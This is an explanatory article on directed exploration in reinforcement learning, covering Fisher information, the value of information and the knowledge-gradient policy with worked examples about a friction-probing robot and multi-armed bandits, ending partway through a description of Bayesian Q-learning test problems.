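# Fisher Information and Knowledge-Gradient Criteria for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning

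## What is directed exploration, and what does a reader need to know first?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns by trial which actions bring it the most reward over time. Nobody tells the agent the right action, so it has to gather its own experience, which is often slow or expensive. Exploration means choosing actions for the information they yield. Undirected exploration chooses them at random, while directed exploration chooses them based on what the agent has and hasn't learned, usually with a criterion that scores each possible action by how much the agent is likely to learn from it. Two such criteria are Fisher information, a statistical measure of how precisely an unknown quantity can be estimated from data, and the knowledge gradient, the expected increase in the estimated value of the best option after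 one more observation.

### A puck of unknown friction

In *Poke and Strike* (Aoyama, Moura and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm must strike a puck so that it slides to a target beyond the arm's reach. The arm cannot retrieve the puck afterwards, so it has only one attempt. The right strike depends on the friction between puck and table, which the robot cannot see. It therefore pokes the puck first, watches how it moves, and strikes only when its estimate of the friction is good enough. The estimated coefficients of friction were 0.09 for a puck on ball bearings, 0.12 for a nylon puck and 0.15 for an aluminium one.

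Some pokes are far more useful than others, and elementary mechanics shows why. A sliding puck with friction coefficient μ slows at the rate μg, where g is the acceleration of gravity. If it starts at speed v, it slides v²/(2μg) before stopping. The three pucks would travel as follows.

| Starting speed | μ = 0.09 | μ = 0.12 | μ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 2.3 cm | 1.7 cm | 1.4 cm |
| 1 m/s | 57 cm | 42 cm | 34 cm |

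A camera that locates the puck to within a centimetre cannot distinguish the three cases after the slow push, but it easily can after the fast one. A push can also be too weak to move the object at all. In *A Reach-to-Push Curriculum for Learning Non-Prehensile Loco-Manipulation Across Object Families* (2026), which concerns a robot that pushes objects to a goal, the largest friction force in training was about 94 newtons, for an 8 kg object with a friction coefficient of 1.2. A push of 80 newtons would not move that object, and a robot that knew the mass could conclude only that the coefficient was above about 1.0. The hardest push has a different problem, since it may send the puck out of reach before the real attempt.

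The most informative action is often quite different from the action that completes the task. *ASID* (Memmel, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot arm that must hit a ball of unknown mass to a chosen spot. The arm needs an accurate value for the mass to make the shot, but it can learn the mass from almost any contact with the ball. If it moves at random and never touches the ball, it learns nothing about the mass.

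### States, rewards and values

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. In the puck task, the state consists of the positions and velocities of the arm and puck, the action is a motor command, and the reward could be 1 if the puck reaches the target and 0 otherwise. Friction is a fixed parameter of the transition probabilities. The agent never observes it directly and has to infer it from how states change.

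A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions: it maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment onwards, with each later reward multiplied by a further factor γ between 0 and 1, the discount factor:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Discounting favours reaching the goal sooner. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. A second form, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An agent that knew Q for the best possible policy could act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q in every state.

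In practice the agent has only estimates of these values. Exploitation means taking the action that looks best on current estimates. In exploration, as Langford's *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* defines it, an agent may take suboptimal actions to gather the information it needs to act optimally, or nearly so, later. Poking the puck fits this definition because a poke brings no reward and is useful only for the strike that follows.

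Much of the theory starts from a simpler problem, the multi-armed bandit, which has only one state. The agent repeatedly picks among several options (called "arms", after slot machines) with unknown average rewards. The penalty for exploring depends on how performance is measured. Regret is the gap between the reward the agent obtained and the reward the best choice would have given. In a clinical trial every patient's outcome matters, so the relevant measure is cumulative regret, the sum over all choices. The puck robot is closer to pure exploration, where only the quality of the final decision matters and the experiments before it carry almost no penalty. A method that does well on one of these measures can do poorly on the other.

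### Undirected and directed exploration

The division of exploration methods into undirected and directed goes back to Thrun (1992), *Efficient Exploration In Reinforcement Learning*. In the simplest undirected method, the agent ignores everything it has learned and picks each of its A available actions with probability 1/A. When actions are continuous, such as motor torques, the equivalent is to add random noise to the commands. Both are called uniform random exploration, the usual baseline for more sophisticated methods.

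A milder version, ε-greedy, takes the action that currently looks best with probability 1 − ε and a random one with probability ε. Many implementations shrink ε as learning goes on, because with a constant ε the agent never stops choosing some actions at random. *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ladosz, Weng and colleagues, 2022) describes random exploration as the most common technique in the field and ε-greedy as its most common form.

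With two actions and ε = 0.1, an ε-greedy agent takes the action with the higher estimated reward 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. These odds are the same whether the estimates are 9 and 1 or 5.1 and 4.9, although in the second case the agent has little reason to prefer either action. Boltzmann exploration, which weights each action by the exponential of its estimated reward, partly fixes this. With its temperature parameter set to 1, it splits the close case 55 to 45. But it still uses only the estimates, so it treats an estimate based on a thousand trials the same as one based on a single trial.

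Thrun and Moller argue in *Active Exploration in Dynamic Environments* that random actions keep the agent in regions it already knows well while others remain almost untouched. Random exploration can also repeat harmful mistakes, and they compare the agent to a child that burns itself again and again because it is in its random phase. They propose choosing the actions with the greatest expected gain in knowledge instead. Where states and actions are few enough to list, that can mean preferring those the agent has tried least often or least recently, or where its predictions have been worst. For continuous problems, Thrun and Moller trained a second neural network, a "competence map", to predict the error of the agent's model of the world in each region, and steered the agent towards regions with large predicted errors.

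They also acknowledged a weakness in their method, which is designed to explore more or less everything. Many state spaces are too large to cover even once, so a practical method needs some notion of relevance that limits exploration to where it matters. Much of the later work on Fisher information and the knowledge gradient is an attempt to provide one.

### Beliefs and how data change them

An agent needs some record of its own uncertainty to direct its exploration. This record is usually a belief, a probability distribution over the unknown quantities given the data so far. The prior is the belief before an observation, and the posterior is the belief after it. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of each possible value is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the observed data if that value were true.

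With Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions the rule becomes simple arithmetic. Suppose that before any poke the robot's belief about μ is Gaussian with mean 0.12 and standard deviation 0.04. A firm poke gives a reading of μ with a measurement error whose standard deviation is 0.02. What matters is the precision, which is one divided by the variance. The prior has a precision of 1/0.04² = 625 and the reading 1/0.02² = 2,500. Precisions add, so the posterior has a precision of 3,125, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.018. The new mean is the average of the prior mean and the reading, weighted by their precisions. If the reading is 0.15, the mean becomes

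(625 × 0.12 + 2,500 × 0.15) / 3,125 = 0.144.

A weak poke with a measurement error of 0.08 has a precision of only 156. The same reading of 0.15 would move the mean only to 0.126 and lower the standard deviation only slightly, to 0.036.

The new variance, unlike the new mean, does not depend on the reading, so before touching the puck the robot can calculate exactly how much uncertainty each poke would remove. Outside the Gaussian case with known noise, this calculation is no longer exact, and the agent must average over the readings it might get. In both cases, the agent uses its present belief to forecast what its belief will be after an experiment, and all directed exploration with beliefs depends on this principle.

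A robot's beliefs are seldom this simple. Aoyama and colleagues train an ensemble of neural networks, each of which outputs a mean and a covariance (the table of variances and correlations) for the puck's properties. They merge the outputs into one Gaussian, and the robot stops poking the puck when the uncertainty about every property falls below a threshold.

In principle, an agent can resolve the conflict between exploration and exploitation by treating its belief about the environment as part of the state and computing the policy with the highest expected return. An exploratory action then moves the agent from a vague belief to a more precise one. The exact computation is infeasible for all but small problems because the number of possible beliefs is enormous. Practical criteria avoid it by scoring only the next observation, or the next few, instead of planning through every belief the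 agent might hold.

### Entropy and information gain

One such number comes from information theory. The entropy of a belief measures how spread out it is. For a list of possibilities with probabilities p, it is the sum of −p log p, which equals one bit for a fair coin and zero for a certainty. For a Gaussian with variance s² it is ½ log(2πe s²). Information gain is the entropy before an observation minus the expected entropy after it. In the Gaussian case the constants cancel and leave

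information gain = ½ log₂(prior variance / posterior variance) bits.

The firm poke reduces the variance to 20% of its original value, a gain of 1.16 bits of information, while the feeble poke reduces it only to 80%, a gain of 0.16 bits.

Information gain is a better guide to exploration than surprise. Ladosz and colleagues describe the "noisy TV" problem, in which a novelty-seeking agent finds a television that shows a new random picture each time it presses the remote control, and so keeps pressing forever. The randomness of the pictures is aleatoric uncertainty, which is part of the world itself and remains however much data the agent collects. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. An agent whose model treats the pictures as pure noise gains no information from another press, because the press doesn't reduce its uncertainty about any unknown parameter.

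Information gain does not depend on what the information is for. A bit about the puck's friction counts as much as a bit about the colour of its underside, if the agent is uncertain about both.

### Fisher information and the Cramér-Rao bound

Fisher information measures how strongly the probability of the data depends on the unknown parameter. If a small change in the parameter would make the observed data much more or less likely, the data are informative about it. For data y with probability p(y | θ), where θ may be a list of several parameters, Memmel and colleagues give the standard definition:

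I(θ) = E[ ∇ log p(y | θ) · ∇ log p(y | θ)ᵀ ].

Here ∇ denotes the derivatives with respect to each parameter, and E denotes the average over data generated by the true θ. For a single parameter, the Fisher information is the average squared slope of the log-probability. When there are several parameters, it is a matrix whose off-diagonal entries measure how much the effects of two parameters on the data overlap.

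The simplest example is n independent measurements y₁, …, yₙ of the same quantity θ, each with Gaussian error of variance σ². Apart from a constant, the log-probability is −Σ(yᵢ − θ)²/(2σ²). Its slope in θ is Σ(yᵢ − θ)/σ². The average square of that slope is nσ²/σ⁴, and so

I(θ) = n/σ².

Twice as many measurements carry twice the information, and so do measurements with half the noise variance.

The Cramér-Rao bound turns this into a limit on accuracy. Under mild technical conditions, no unbiased estimator (one that is right on average) can have a variance below 1/I(θ), or, with several parameters, a covariance matrix smaller than the inverse of I(θ). For the n measurements the limit is σ²/n. Four firm pokes, each with error 0.02, therefore cannot give an unbiased friction estimate with a standard deviation below 0.01, and the plain average of the four readings achieves exactly 0.01. In more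 complicated models, the maximum-likelihood estimate, the parameter value under which the data are most probable, approaches the bound as data accumulate. With little data it may be much less accurate, so the bound does not predict a robot's accuracy after one or two trials.

In the Gaussian example above, the precision of a single firm poke, 2,500, is its Fisher information, and updating the belief meant adding it to the precision of the prior. Fisher information can be calculated without a prior, but in most problems it depends on the parameter that the agent is trying to learn. For example, suppose the robot knows the sliding puck's starting speed and measures the stopping distance v²/(2μg) with an error of one centimetre. The slope of that distance with respect to μ is −v²/(2gμ²), and the Fisher information is the square of the slope divided by the error variance. For μ = 0.12, the bound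 on the standard deviation of the friction estimate is 0.003 at a speed of 1 m/s and 0.07 at 0.2 m/s, which is wider than the whole range of friction coefficients across the three pucks. Both figures change with μ, and information is greatest where friction is low, so an agent has to plan its experiments around a guess and revise the guess as data come in. The same calculation extends from one measurement to the whole path of a robot's motion.

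### The value of information

Neither entropy nor Fisher information makes any reference to decisions. The value of information does. It is the expected quality of the agent's decision if it makes the observation first, minus the expected quality if it decides now:

value of information = E[ best expected reward after seeing y ] − best expected reward now.

Decision analysts developed the idea of the value of information in the 1950s and 1960s. As *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* recounts, Schlaifer (1959) measured it as an expected gain in money, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) as an expected gain in utility, and Howard (1967) as the highest price one should pay for the observation. These measures differ little when the decision-maker is indifferent to risk.

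Suppose the robot thinks the puck is equally likely to have low friction, which calls for a soft strike, or high friction, which calls for a hard one. The wrong strike misses, so the robot succeeds half the time if it strikes now. If a poke would reveal the friction, the robot would always succeed after poking, so the poke is worth 0.5, the increase in the probability of success. If the target is so wide that a medium strike reaches it in either case, the poke still yields one bit of information but is worth nothing, because the robot would succeed without it.

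A relevant observation has no value if it is too weak to change the decision. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that friction is low, and a poke gives the right answer 80% of the time. If the poke indicates high friction, the probability of high friction rises from 10% to 31%. A poke provides about 0.1 bits of information on average, but the soft strike is still the better choice whatever the result. One poke therefore has no value, and a robot that judged pokes one at a time would never make one. Two pokes together do have value: if both indicate high friction, the probability reaches 64%, the robot switches to the hard strike, and its overall chance of success rises from 90% to 92.8%.

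An example by Vazsonyi (1979), cited in *Information Systems in Management Science*, also shows that the value of information need not follow the amount of uncertainty it removes. The same source warns that the definition of this value is straightforward but extremely difficult to apply to real situations. To compute the value of a poke, the robot needs a belief, a forecast of possible readings, and the best decision after each reading. To compute Fisher information, it needs only a model of how the data depend on the parameter.

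This difference in demands reflects where the two main criteria come from. Fisher information comes from statistics and the theory of experimental design, and engineers adopted it for system identification, which means fitting a model of a machine to its inputs and outputs. Memmel and colleagues trace work on choosing the inputs back to the 1970s, much of it done by maximising some function of the Fisher information matrix. The knowledge gradient, which is the value of information for a single further test, comes from operations research, the mathematical study of decisions in business and logistics. A typical problem there is to find the best of several designs with a small budget of tests.

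## How does the knowledge gradient choose what to try next?

The knowledge gradient (KG) is simplest in problems without changing states, such as ranking and selection. In this problem, an agent has a fixed budget of noisy measurements to compare several options of unknown value, such as candidate drugs or materials. After each measurement, it updates its beliefs and decides which option to measure next. When the budget runs out, it picks the option with the highest estimate. An agent that follows KG always takes the measurement with the highest value of information, as if it had to make its final pick immediately afterwards.

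Before the knowledge gradient had its name, Gupta and Miescke used the idea in *Bayesian look ahead one stage sampling allocations* (1994) to look for the largest of several Gaussian means, planning one stage of sampling ahead. They developed the approach further in *Bayesian look ahead one-stage sampling allocations for selection of the best population* (1996). It attracted little attention until Peter Frazier, then a doctoral student of Warren Powell at Princeton, took it up. Frazier, Powell and Savas Dayanik published the first knowledge-gradient paper in 2008, for options with independent values, and extended it in 2009 to options with related values. Powell recounts in *The Knowledge Gradient* that the 2009 paper won a "Test of Time" award in 2025 from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. His group has since applied the idea to many other problems, including some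 in which each action also changes the state.

### The formula for independent Gaussian beliefs

Suppose the agent's belief about an option is Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation σ, and each measurement has a Gaussian error with standard deviation τ. Precisions add, as they did for the robot's pokes, so the new mean is a weighted average of m and the reading, with a weight of σ²/(σ² + τ²) on the reading. Before the measurement, the agent expects a reading of m with variance σ² + τ². The σ² is there because the agent does not know the true value, and the τ² comes from measurement error. Seen from beforehand, the new mean is therefore a Gaussian quantity centred on m, with standard deviation

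s = σ²/(σ² + τ²) × √(σ² + τ²) = σ²/√(σ² + τ²).

This s is the predicted change in the estimate. A very precise measurement makes s almost equal to σ, while a very noisy one makes it almost zero.

Let d be the distance between m and the best estimate among the other options, and suppose the option trails by d. Its new estimate will be m + sZ, where Z is a standard Gaussian variable (mean 0, variance 1). The agent changes its pick only if sZ is greater than d, and then it gains sZ − d. Averaging over Z gives

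KG = ∫ (sz − d) φ(z) dz, taken from z = d/s to infinity,

= s φ(d/s) − d Φ(−d/s)

= s f(−d/s), where f(z) = z Φ(z) + φ(z).

Here φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. If the option leads by d instead, the agent changes its pick only when the option's estimate drops by more than d, and its gain is the loss it avoids by switching. The same formula holds because the density is symmetric.

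The function f falls quickly as its argument decreases, from 0.399 at 0 to 0.083 at −1, 0.008 at −2 and 0.0004 at −3. An option is therefore worth measuring if its estimate could plausibly move by as much as the gap d, but hardly worth measuring if the gap is three times the predicted change.

The formula assumes that the agent knows the noise variance. *Sequential sampling to myopically maximize the expected value of information* derives a related one-step rule for when the agent must also estimate the variance.

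### A worked example

Suppose options A, B and C have estimates of 10, 9 and 2, with standard deviations σ of 1, 2 and 5, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation τ of 2. For option B, the predicted change is s = 4/√8 = 1.414 and the gap to A is d = 1, so d/s = 0.707. Then f(−0.707) = 0.311 − 0.707 × 0.240 = 0.141, and KG = 1.414 × 0.141 = 0.200. The table gives the information gain, ½ ln(1 + σ²/τ²), in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits).

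| Option | Estimate | Standard deviation | s | d | KG | Chance that the pick changes | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 0.447 | 1 | 0.002 | 1.3% | 0.11 |
| B | 9 | 2 | 1.414 | 1 | 0.200 | 24% | 0.35 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 4.642 | 8 | 0.080 | 4.2% | 0.99 |

An agent that follows KG measures B, while one that maximises information gain measures C. The belief about C is the least certain, so measuring C removes the most uncertainty. But C trails A by 8, and only about one reading in 24 would put C in the lead. When that happens, the agent gains 1.9 on average, compared with 0.8 for B, but it happens too rarely to give C the higher KG. If C's estimate were −100 instead of 2, its information gain would still be 0.99, and its KG would be practically zero.

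An agent that measured an option chosen uniformly at random would gain 0.094 on average, slightly less than half the gain from measuring B.

The ranking changes as measurements come in. If measuring B returns exactly 9, B's estimate stays at 9, but its standard deviation falls to 1.41 and its KG drops to 0.044. Option C, whose KG is still 0.080, is now the best one to measure.

### Correlated beliefs

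Similar drugs tend to work similarly well, so a test of one is also evidence about the others. The agent can represent this with a joint Gaussian belief, in which a covariance for each pair of options records how strongly their values go together. When it measures option x, the estimate of every option i then moves by sᵢZ, with the same Z for all of them, where

sᵢ = covariance of i and x, divided by √(σₓ² + τ²).

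The KG of measuring x is the expected highest estimate after the measurement minus the highest estimate now. Each option's future estimate is a linear function of Z with slope sᵢ. The agent finds which line is highest over each range of Z, then uses the same function f to add up the gains at the points where the highest line changes.

Suppose B and C in the example have a correlation of 0.8, while A is independent of both. The KG of measuring B remains 0.200, but the KG of measuring C rises from 0.080 to 0.237. The agent should now measure C, even though C will probably not be its final pick. Measuring C is predicted to shift the estimate of B by 1.49, slightly more than the 1.41 from measuring B directly, because the true values of C vary much more than those of B and the same measurement noise obscures them less.

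According to Powell, this version of KG seems to have been the first policy to explicitly account for correlations between beliefs. For k options, its computation grows as k² log k, compared with k when beliefs are independent.

### When rewards count along the way

So far only the final pick has mattered, which operations researchers call offline learning. In an online problem, such as choosing which advertisement to show each visitor, the agent collects the reward of every option it tries. Ilya Ryzhov, Powell and Frazier adapted KG to this case in 2012. Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook (2016), in *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy*, describe the reasoning behind the rule. The agent treats its present choice as the last one it can learn from. It expects to collect the estimated reward now, and then to take whichever option looks best for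 the rest of the time. Its score for each option is therefore

estimated reward + H × KG,

where H is the number of choices still to come after this one. If rewards are discounted by γ and the problem never ends, H is γ/(1 − γ).

With independent beliefs, the scores in the worked example are 10 + 0.002H for A, 9 + 0.200H for B and 2 + 0.080H for C, where H is the number of choices left after this one. The agent takes A if H is five or less and B if H is six or more. It never takes C, because B has both a higher estimate and a higher KG. As H shrinks, the agent explores less, without any setting to tune.

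Powell regards KG's freedom from tuning as one of its main advantages. The most popular alternative, upper confidence bounds, adds an uncertainty bonus to each estimate. This is quick to compute, but the size of the bonus depends on a parameter that is hard to set. Powell recommends KG mainly where experiments are expensive and the agent has useful prior knowledge.

Accounting for correlations seems to help less online. Edwards and colleagues simulated ten options with correlated Gaussian values. Among agents that updated their beliefs with the true correlations, those that ignored correlations when computing KG did clearly better than those that used the full correlated formula, though Edwards and colleagues could not explain why. Agents that also ignored correlations when updating did much worse, so most of the benefit of accounting for correlations may come from the updating.

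### Guarantees

KG is optimal by definition if the budget is a single measurement. An agent with Gaussian beliefs that follows KG is also certain to find the best option as the number of measurements grows without limit. The KG of an option shrinks towards zero as the agent keeps measuring it, while that of a neglected option stays above zero as long as any uncertainty about it remains. The neglected option therefore eventually has the highest KG, and the agent measures it. Wang and Powell (2016), in *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy*, note that KG is the only stationary policy (one that does not depend on how many measurements remain) that is optimal both for a single measurement and in the limit. Frazier and Powell proved in 2011 that interval estimation, a popular confidence-bound method, is not guaranteed to converge to the best option.

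KG is also optimal for any budget when there are only two options. Both options then have the same d, so the agent measures the one with the larger s. If the noise is equal, that is the option it is less sure about.

For budgets between one and infinity with more than two options, Wang and Powell derived the first bound. They treat KG as a greedy algorithm, one that always takes the step with the largest immediate gain. Greedy algorithms come with guarantees when returns diminish, meaning that an extra measurement never adds more to a larger set of measurements than to a smaller one. Mathematicians call this property submodularity. Let v(Z) be the value of information of an allocation Z, which lists how many times to measure each option. If v is submodular, then for a budget of N measurements

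value of KG / value of the best policy ≥ 1 − ((N − 1)/N)ᴺ ≥ 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632.

The guarantee is 75% for two measurements and 65% for ten.

Wang and Powell define a policy's value in this ratio as the average of v(Z) over allocations Z, weighted by the probability that the policy ends up with each one. Here v(Z) is itself an average over all the readings that Z could produce, not only those that led the policy to Z. No policy can therefore do better than the best allocation fixed in advance. This means the bound leaves out the benefit of reacting to readings, which is much of the reason for choosing measurements one at a time.

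The same percentage holds for the ordinary expected value if returns diminish along every possible sequence of readings. Wang and Powell prove that this stronger condition always fails for independent Gaussian beliefs with noisy measurements. In the worked example, a reading of 11 for option B would raise its estimate to 10, equal to A's. A second measurement of B would then be worth 0.326, compared with 0.200 for the first.

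Even the weaker condition is known to hold only in some cases. Wang and Powell prove it for two options with equal prior estimates. With unequal estimates, measuring one option doesn't raise the value of measuring the other if the squared gap d² is no larger than the total variance that the measurements so far should remove. For A and B the squared gap is 1. One measurement of B removes a variance of 2, which is enough, but one measurement of A removes only 0.2. With more options or correlated beliefs there is no simple formula, so one has to check the condition numerically.

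Wang and Powell also tested KG in simulations against confidence-bound methods, a rule that eliminates the worst options in stages, equal sampling of every option, and always measuring the current leader. The test problems had 100 and 169 options, with a budget of five measurements per option, and they ran each policy 1,000 times. KG did as well as the other policies or significantly better, especially early on, but no policy was best on every problem or by every criterion. They concluded that a theoretical guarantee does not reliably predict which policy will do best on a given problem.

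### The S-curve

KG looks one measurement ahead, so it can miss cases where one measurement is worth almost nothing but several would be worth a lot. The robot that was 90% sure of low friction had this problem, because one poke could not change its strike but two could. The same happens with Gaussian beliefs when measurements are noisy.

Suppose the agent knows that one option is worth exactly 10. It estimates that a second is worth 9, with a standard deviation of σ = 1, and its measurements of that option have a noise standard deviation of τ = 4. Averaging n measurements divides the noise variance by n, so the predicted change after n measurements is s = σ²/√(σ² + τ²/n). The value of all n measurements together is then s f(−d/s), where d = 1 is the gap between the two options' estimated values.

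| Measurements | Value | Value per measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| 16 | 0.025 | 0.0016 |
| 64 | 0.059 | 0.0009 |
| Unlimited | 0.083 | – |

The value is almost flat at first, then climbs steeply, then levels off, forming an S-curve. An offline agent with nothing else to measure loses nothing by following KG, because even a tiny positive score is better than zero. KG can perform poorly when the budget could go to other options, or when each trial gives up reward. An online agent compares 10 with 9 + 0.000001H, so it would try the uncertain option only if more than about a million choices remained. Yet with 10,000 choices left, 16 trials of that option would give up about 16 in reward and gain about 250 afterwards. Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy, who developed information-directed sampling, used this weakness to construct a counterexample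 to the online rule.

The S-curve also affects how to divide a measurement budget. Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, found that with many identical options it is often better to ignore some than to spread measurements evenly. For example, suppose there are 100 options with the same prior estimate, a prior standard deviation of 1, a noise standard deviation of 10, and a budget of 100 measurements. If the agent measures each option once, its final pick is worth on average 0.25 more than the prior estimate. If it chooses ten options arbitrarily and measures each ten times, the pick is worth on average 0.46 more. Measuring every option once does worse because single readings are so noisy that the highest is mostly due to luck.

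Economists knew much earlier that information may not have diminishing returns. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, traces the point to Radner and Stiglitz (1984). Whitmeyer also shows that whether returns diminish depends on how one measures the amount of information. They always diminish under one natural measure and almost never under another. Bikhchandani and Mamer (2013), in *Decreasing Marginal Value of Information Under Symmetric Loss*, argue that no plausible general rule holds and that positive results need restrictions on the decision problem. Their own result covers a risk-neutral decision-maker with symmetric losses.

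For ranking and selection, Frazier and Powell showed that returns diminish once the agent has measured every option often enough. For the earlier measurements, where returns may still be increasing, they proposed a rule called KG(*). For each option, the agent finds the number of repeated measurements with the highest average value per measurement and uses that average as the option's score. In the table, the average peaks at about 17 measurements, which raises the uncertain option's score from 0.000001 to 0.0016. The agent still takes only one measurement before recalculating, so it can change course if the readings are discouraging.

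### Dominated actions

Edwards and colleagues found a different flaw in the online KG rule. They call an option dominated if another has a higher estimated reward and less data behind it, which makes the other option better for both exploitation and exploration. For independent options with discounted rewards and no end date, choosing a dominated option is never optimal, but the online KG rule sometimes does so.

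Suppose two options either succeed or fail, with a uniform prior on each success probability. The first has failed once and the second has failed twice, so their estimated success rates are 1/3 and 1/4. Another failure would lower the first option's estimate to 1/4, a tie, and a success would keep it in front. Neither result gives the agent a reason to switch, so the first option's KG is zero. The second option has a 1/4 probability of succeeding on its next try, which would raise its estimate to 2/5, so its KG is 1/4 × (2/5 − 1/3) = 1/60. With γ = 0.9 and no end date, H is 9. The first option then scores 0.33 and the second scores 0.25 + 9/60 = 0.40, so the agent tries the second.

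If that trial succeeds, the agent behaves just as oddly and immediately switches to the other option. The successful option now leads with 2/5, and one more trial of it cannot remove that lead, so its KG is zero. An optimal policy for such problems always stays with an option that has just succeeded.

Edwards and colleagues prove that the knowledge gradient (KG) can take dominated actions whenever rewards have a lower limit. This happens because KG counts only results that would change which option looks best. For a trailing option these are good results, and for the leading option they are bad ones. When rewards are success or failure and successes are rare, one success raises an estimate by much more than one failure lowers it, which favours the trailing option. The problem disappears with Gaussian rewards, because good and bad surprises are symmetric. Rewards with a lower limit can also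 undermine offline learning. If they are exponentially distributed, the offline rule may never measure the leading option.

Edwards and colleagues tested three corrections.

- **Non-dominated KG** simply forbids dominated options and takes the highest KG score among the rest.
- **Positive KG** changes the score of the leading option so that it counts good results. It replaces the runner-up's estimate with a threshold the same distance above the leader and asks how far a good result would exceed it.
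- **KG-index** scores each option on its own. It finds the fixed payment per choice that would make the agent indifferent between the payment and the option, if the agent could learn from only one trial. This approximates the Gittins index, which gives the optimal policy for independent options with discounted rewards and no end date, but is hard to compute.

For the two options above, with H = 9, the scores are as follows.

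| Rule | Failed once | Failed twice |
|---|---|---|
| Original KG | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Positive KG | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| KG-index | 0.46 | 0.35 |

Both corrected rules favour the option that has failed only once, and Edwards and colleagues proved that neither rule ever takes a dominated action.

Edwards and colleagues then ran 160,000 simulations for most problems. With two options and uniform priors, both non-dominated KG and positive KG beat the original. With ten options the three were almost identical, because one option usually had an estimated success rate above one half, so the flaw seldom affected the choice. When success rates were low, the original rule performed so poorly that always choosing the current leader did better. Forbidding dominated options recovered much of the loss, and positive KG recovered more. Low success rates are normal in direct mail and online advertising, and they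 think the original rule is unlikely to work well there.

The same simulations included Thompson sampling, which randomly draws a possible value for each option from the agent's beliefs and chooses the option with the highest draw. With uniform priors, it lost 1.3–4% of the optimal reward with two options and 6–15% with ten, far more than the KG rules. It explores thoroughly in the long run, but when rewards are discounted it gives up too much reward early on.

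With Gaussian rewards, KG avoids dominated actions but still makes mistakes. It can abandon an option just after a result that raised the option's Gittins index, which the optimal policy never does. KG came closest to optimal when individual measurements were precise. It was weakest when the noise variance was between one and ten times the prior variance, where an agent has to plan several measurements ahead. With far noisier measurements, learning took so long that choosing the option that currently looked best was again effective.

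## How does the knowledge gradient work when actions also change the state?

In ranking and selection, an agent can measure any option at any time. In a Markov decision process, it can try only the actions available in its current state. Each action earns a reward, yields information and affects the next state, which determines what the agent can learn there. The knowledge-gradient rule for bandits accounts for the reward and the information but ignores the change of state.

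Suppose a robot can enter a room that it knows to be worth 5, or an empty passage that is the only way to an unexplored room. Entering the passage brings no reward and no new information, so a calculation based only on the next observation gives it no value. This is the S-curve problem again, except that the agent needs several moves, instead of several measurements, to gain useful information.

The agent also never observes a state's value directly. After one step, it has seen only one of the rewards that make up that value, so it uses its own estimate of the next state's value in place of the rest. This is called bootstrapping, and it can spread errors from one state's estimate to another's.

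### The value of perfect information

Dearden, Friedman and Russell (1998), in *Bayesian Q-learning*, gave the agent a belief about Q(s, a) for every state and action. They then asked how much the agent would gain if it learned the true value q of one action. It gains only if the news changes its choice. Let a₁ be the action with the highest estimate in state s and a₂ the runner-up, and write E[Q] for an estimate. The gain is

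for a₁: E[Q(s, a₂)] − q if q is below E[Q(s, a₂)], and otherwise 0;

for any other action: q − E[Q(s, a₁)] if q is above E[Q(s, a₁)], and otherwise 0.

The value of perfect information, VPI(s, a), is the average of this gain over the agent's belief about q. Trying an action that looks inferior costs E[Q(s, a₁)] − E[Q(s, a)] in expected reward. The agent should therefore take the action with the highest VPI minus this cost, which is the same as the action with the highest

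E[Q(s, a)] + VPI(s, a).

With Gaussian beliefs, VPI is the KG formula with the full standard deviation σ in place of the predicted change s. It assumes that one trial would remove all uncertainty about the action. For options A, B and C from the bandit example, VPI gives the following:

| Option | Estimate | Standard deviation | KG | VPI | Estimate + VPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.083 | 10.08 |
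| B | 9 | 2 | 0.200 | 0.396 | 9.40 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 0.080 | 0.116 | 2.12 |

VPI is an upper limit on the value of one trial, and it can be far too high. For A, it is about 40 times the KG because a single noisy trial hardly changes an estimate that is already fairly precise. Dearden and colleagues suggested multiplying VPI by a constant to correct for this but left the idea for later work.

The rule can also explore too little. In the table, the agent takes A. If A's rewards keep matching what the agent expects, A's score settles at 10 while B's stays at 9.40, so the agent never tries B, even though B has a 31% chance of being worth more than 10. Dearden and colleagues acknowledged that under their rule the agent may neglect some actions this way. Their proof that the agent converges on the best policy assumes that it tries every action infinitely often, which VPI does not ensure. Choosing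 actions at random, with probabilities based on the scores, would restore the guarantee.

Updating the beliefs is harder than in a bandit because the agent sees a reward and a new state, not a complete return. Dearden and colleagues tried two solutions. "Moment updating" treats the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state as if it were a real return. It is quick, but the agent becomes confident too soon. "Mixture updating" computes the updated belief for each possible return from the next state and averages these beliefs. This makes the agent more cautious but requires numerical integration.

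They compared the methods on three small problems:

- **Chain.** One action moves the agent step by step towards a reward of 10, and the other returns it to the start with an immediate reward of 2. In 20% of cases the agent slips and does the opposite of what it chose.
- **Loop.** Two five-step loops begin at the same state. One pays 1 per lap and the other pays 2, but the agent completes the better loop only if it chooses correctly at every step.
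- **Maze.** The agent should collect three flags before going to the goal. The maze has 264 states.

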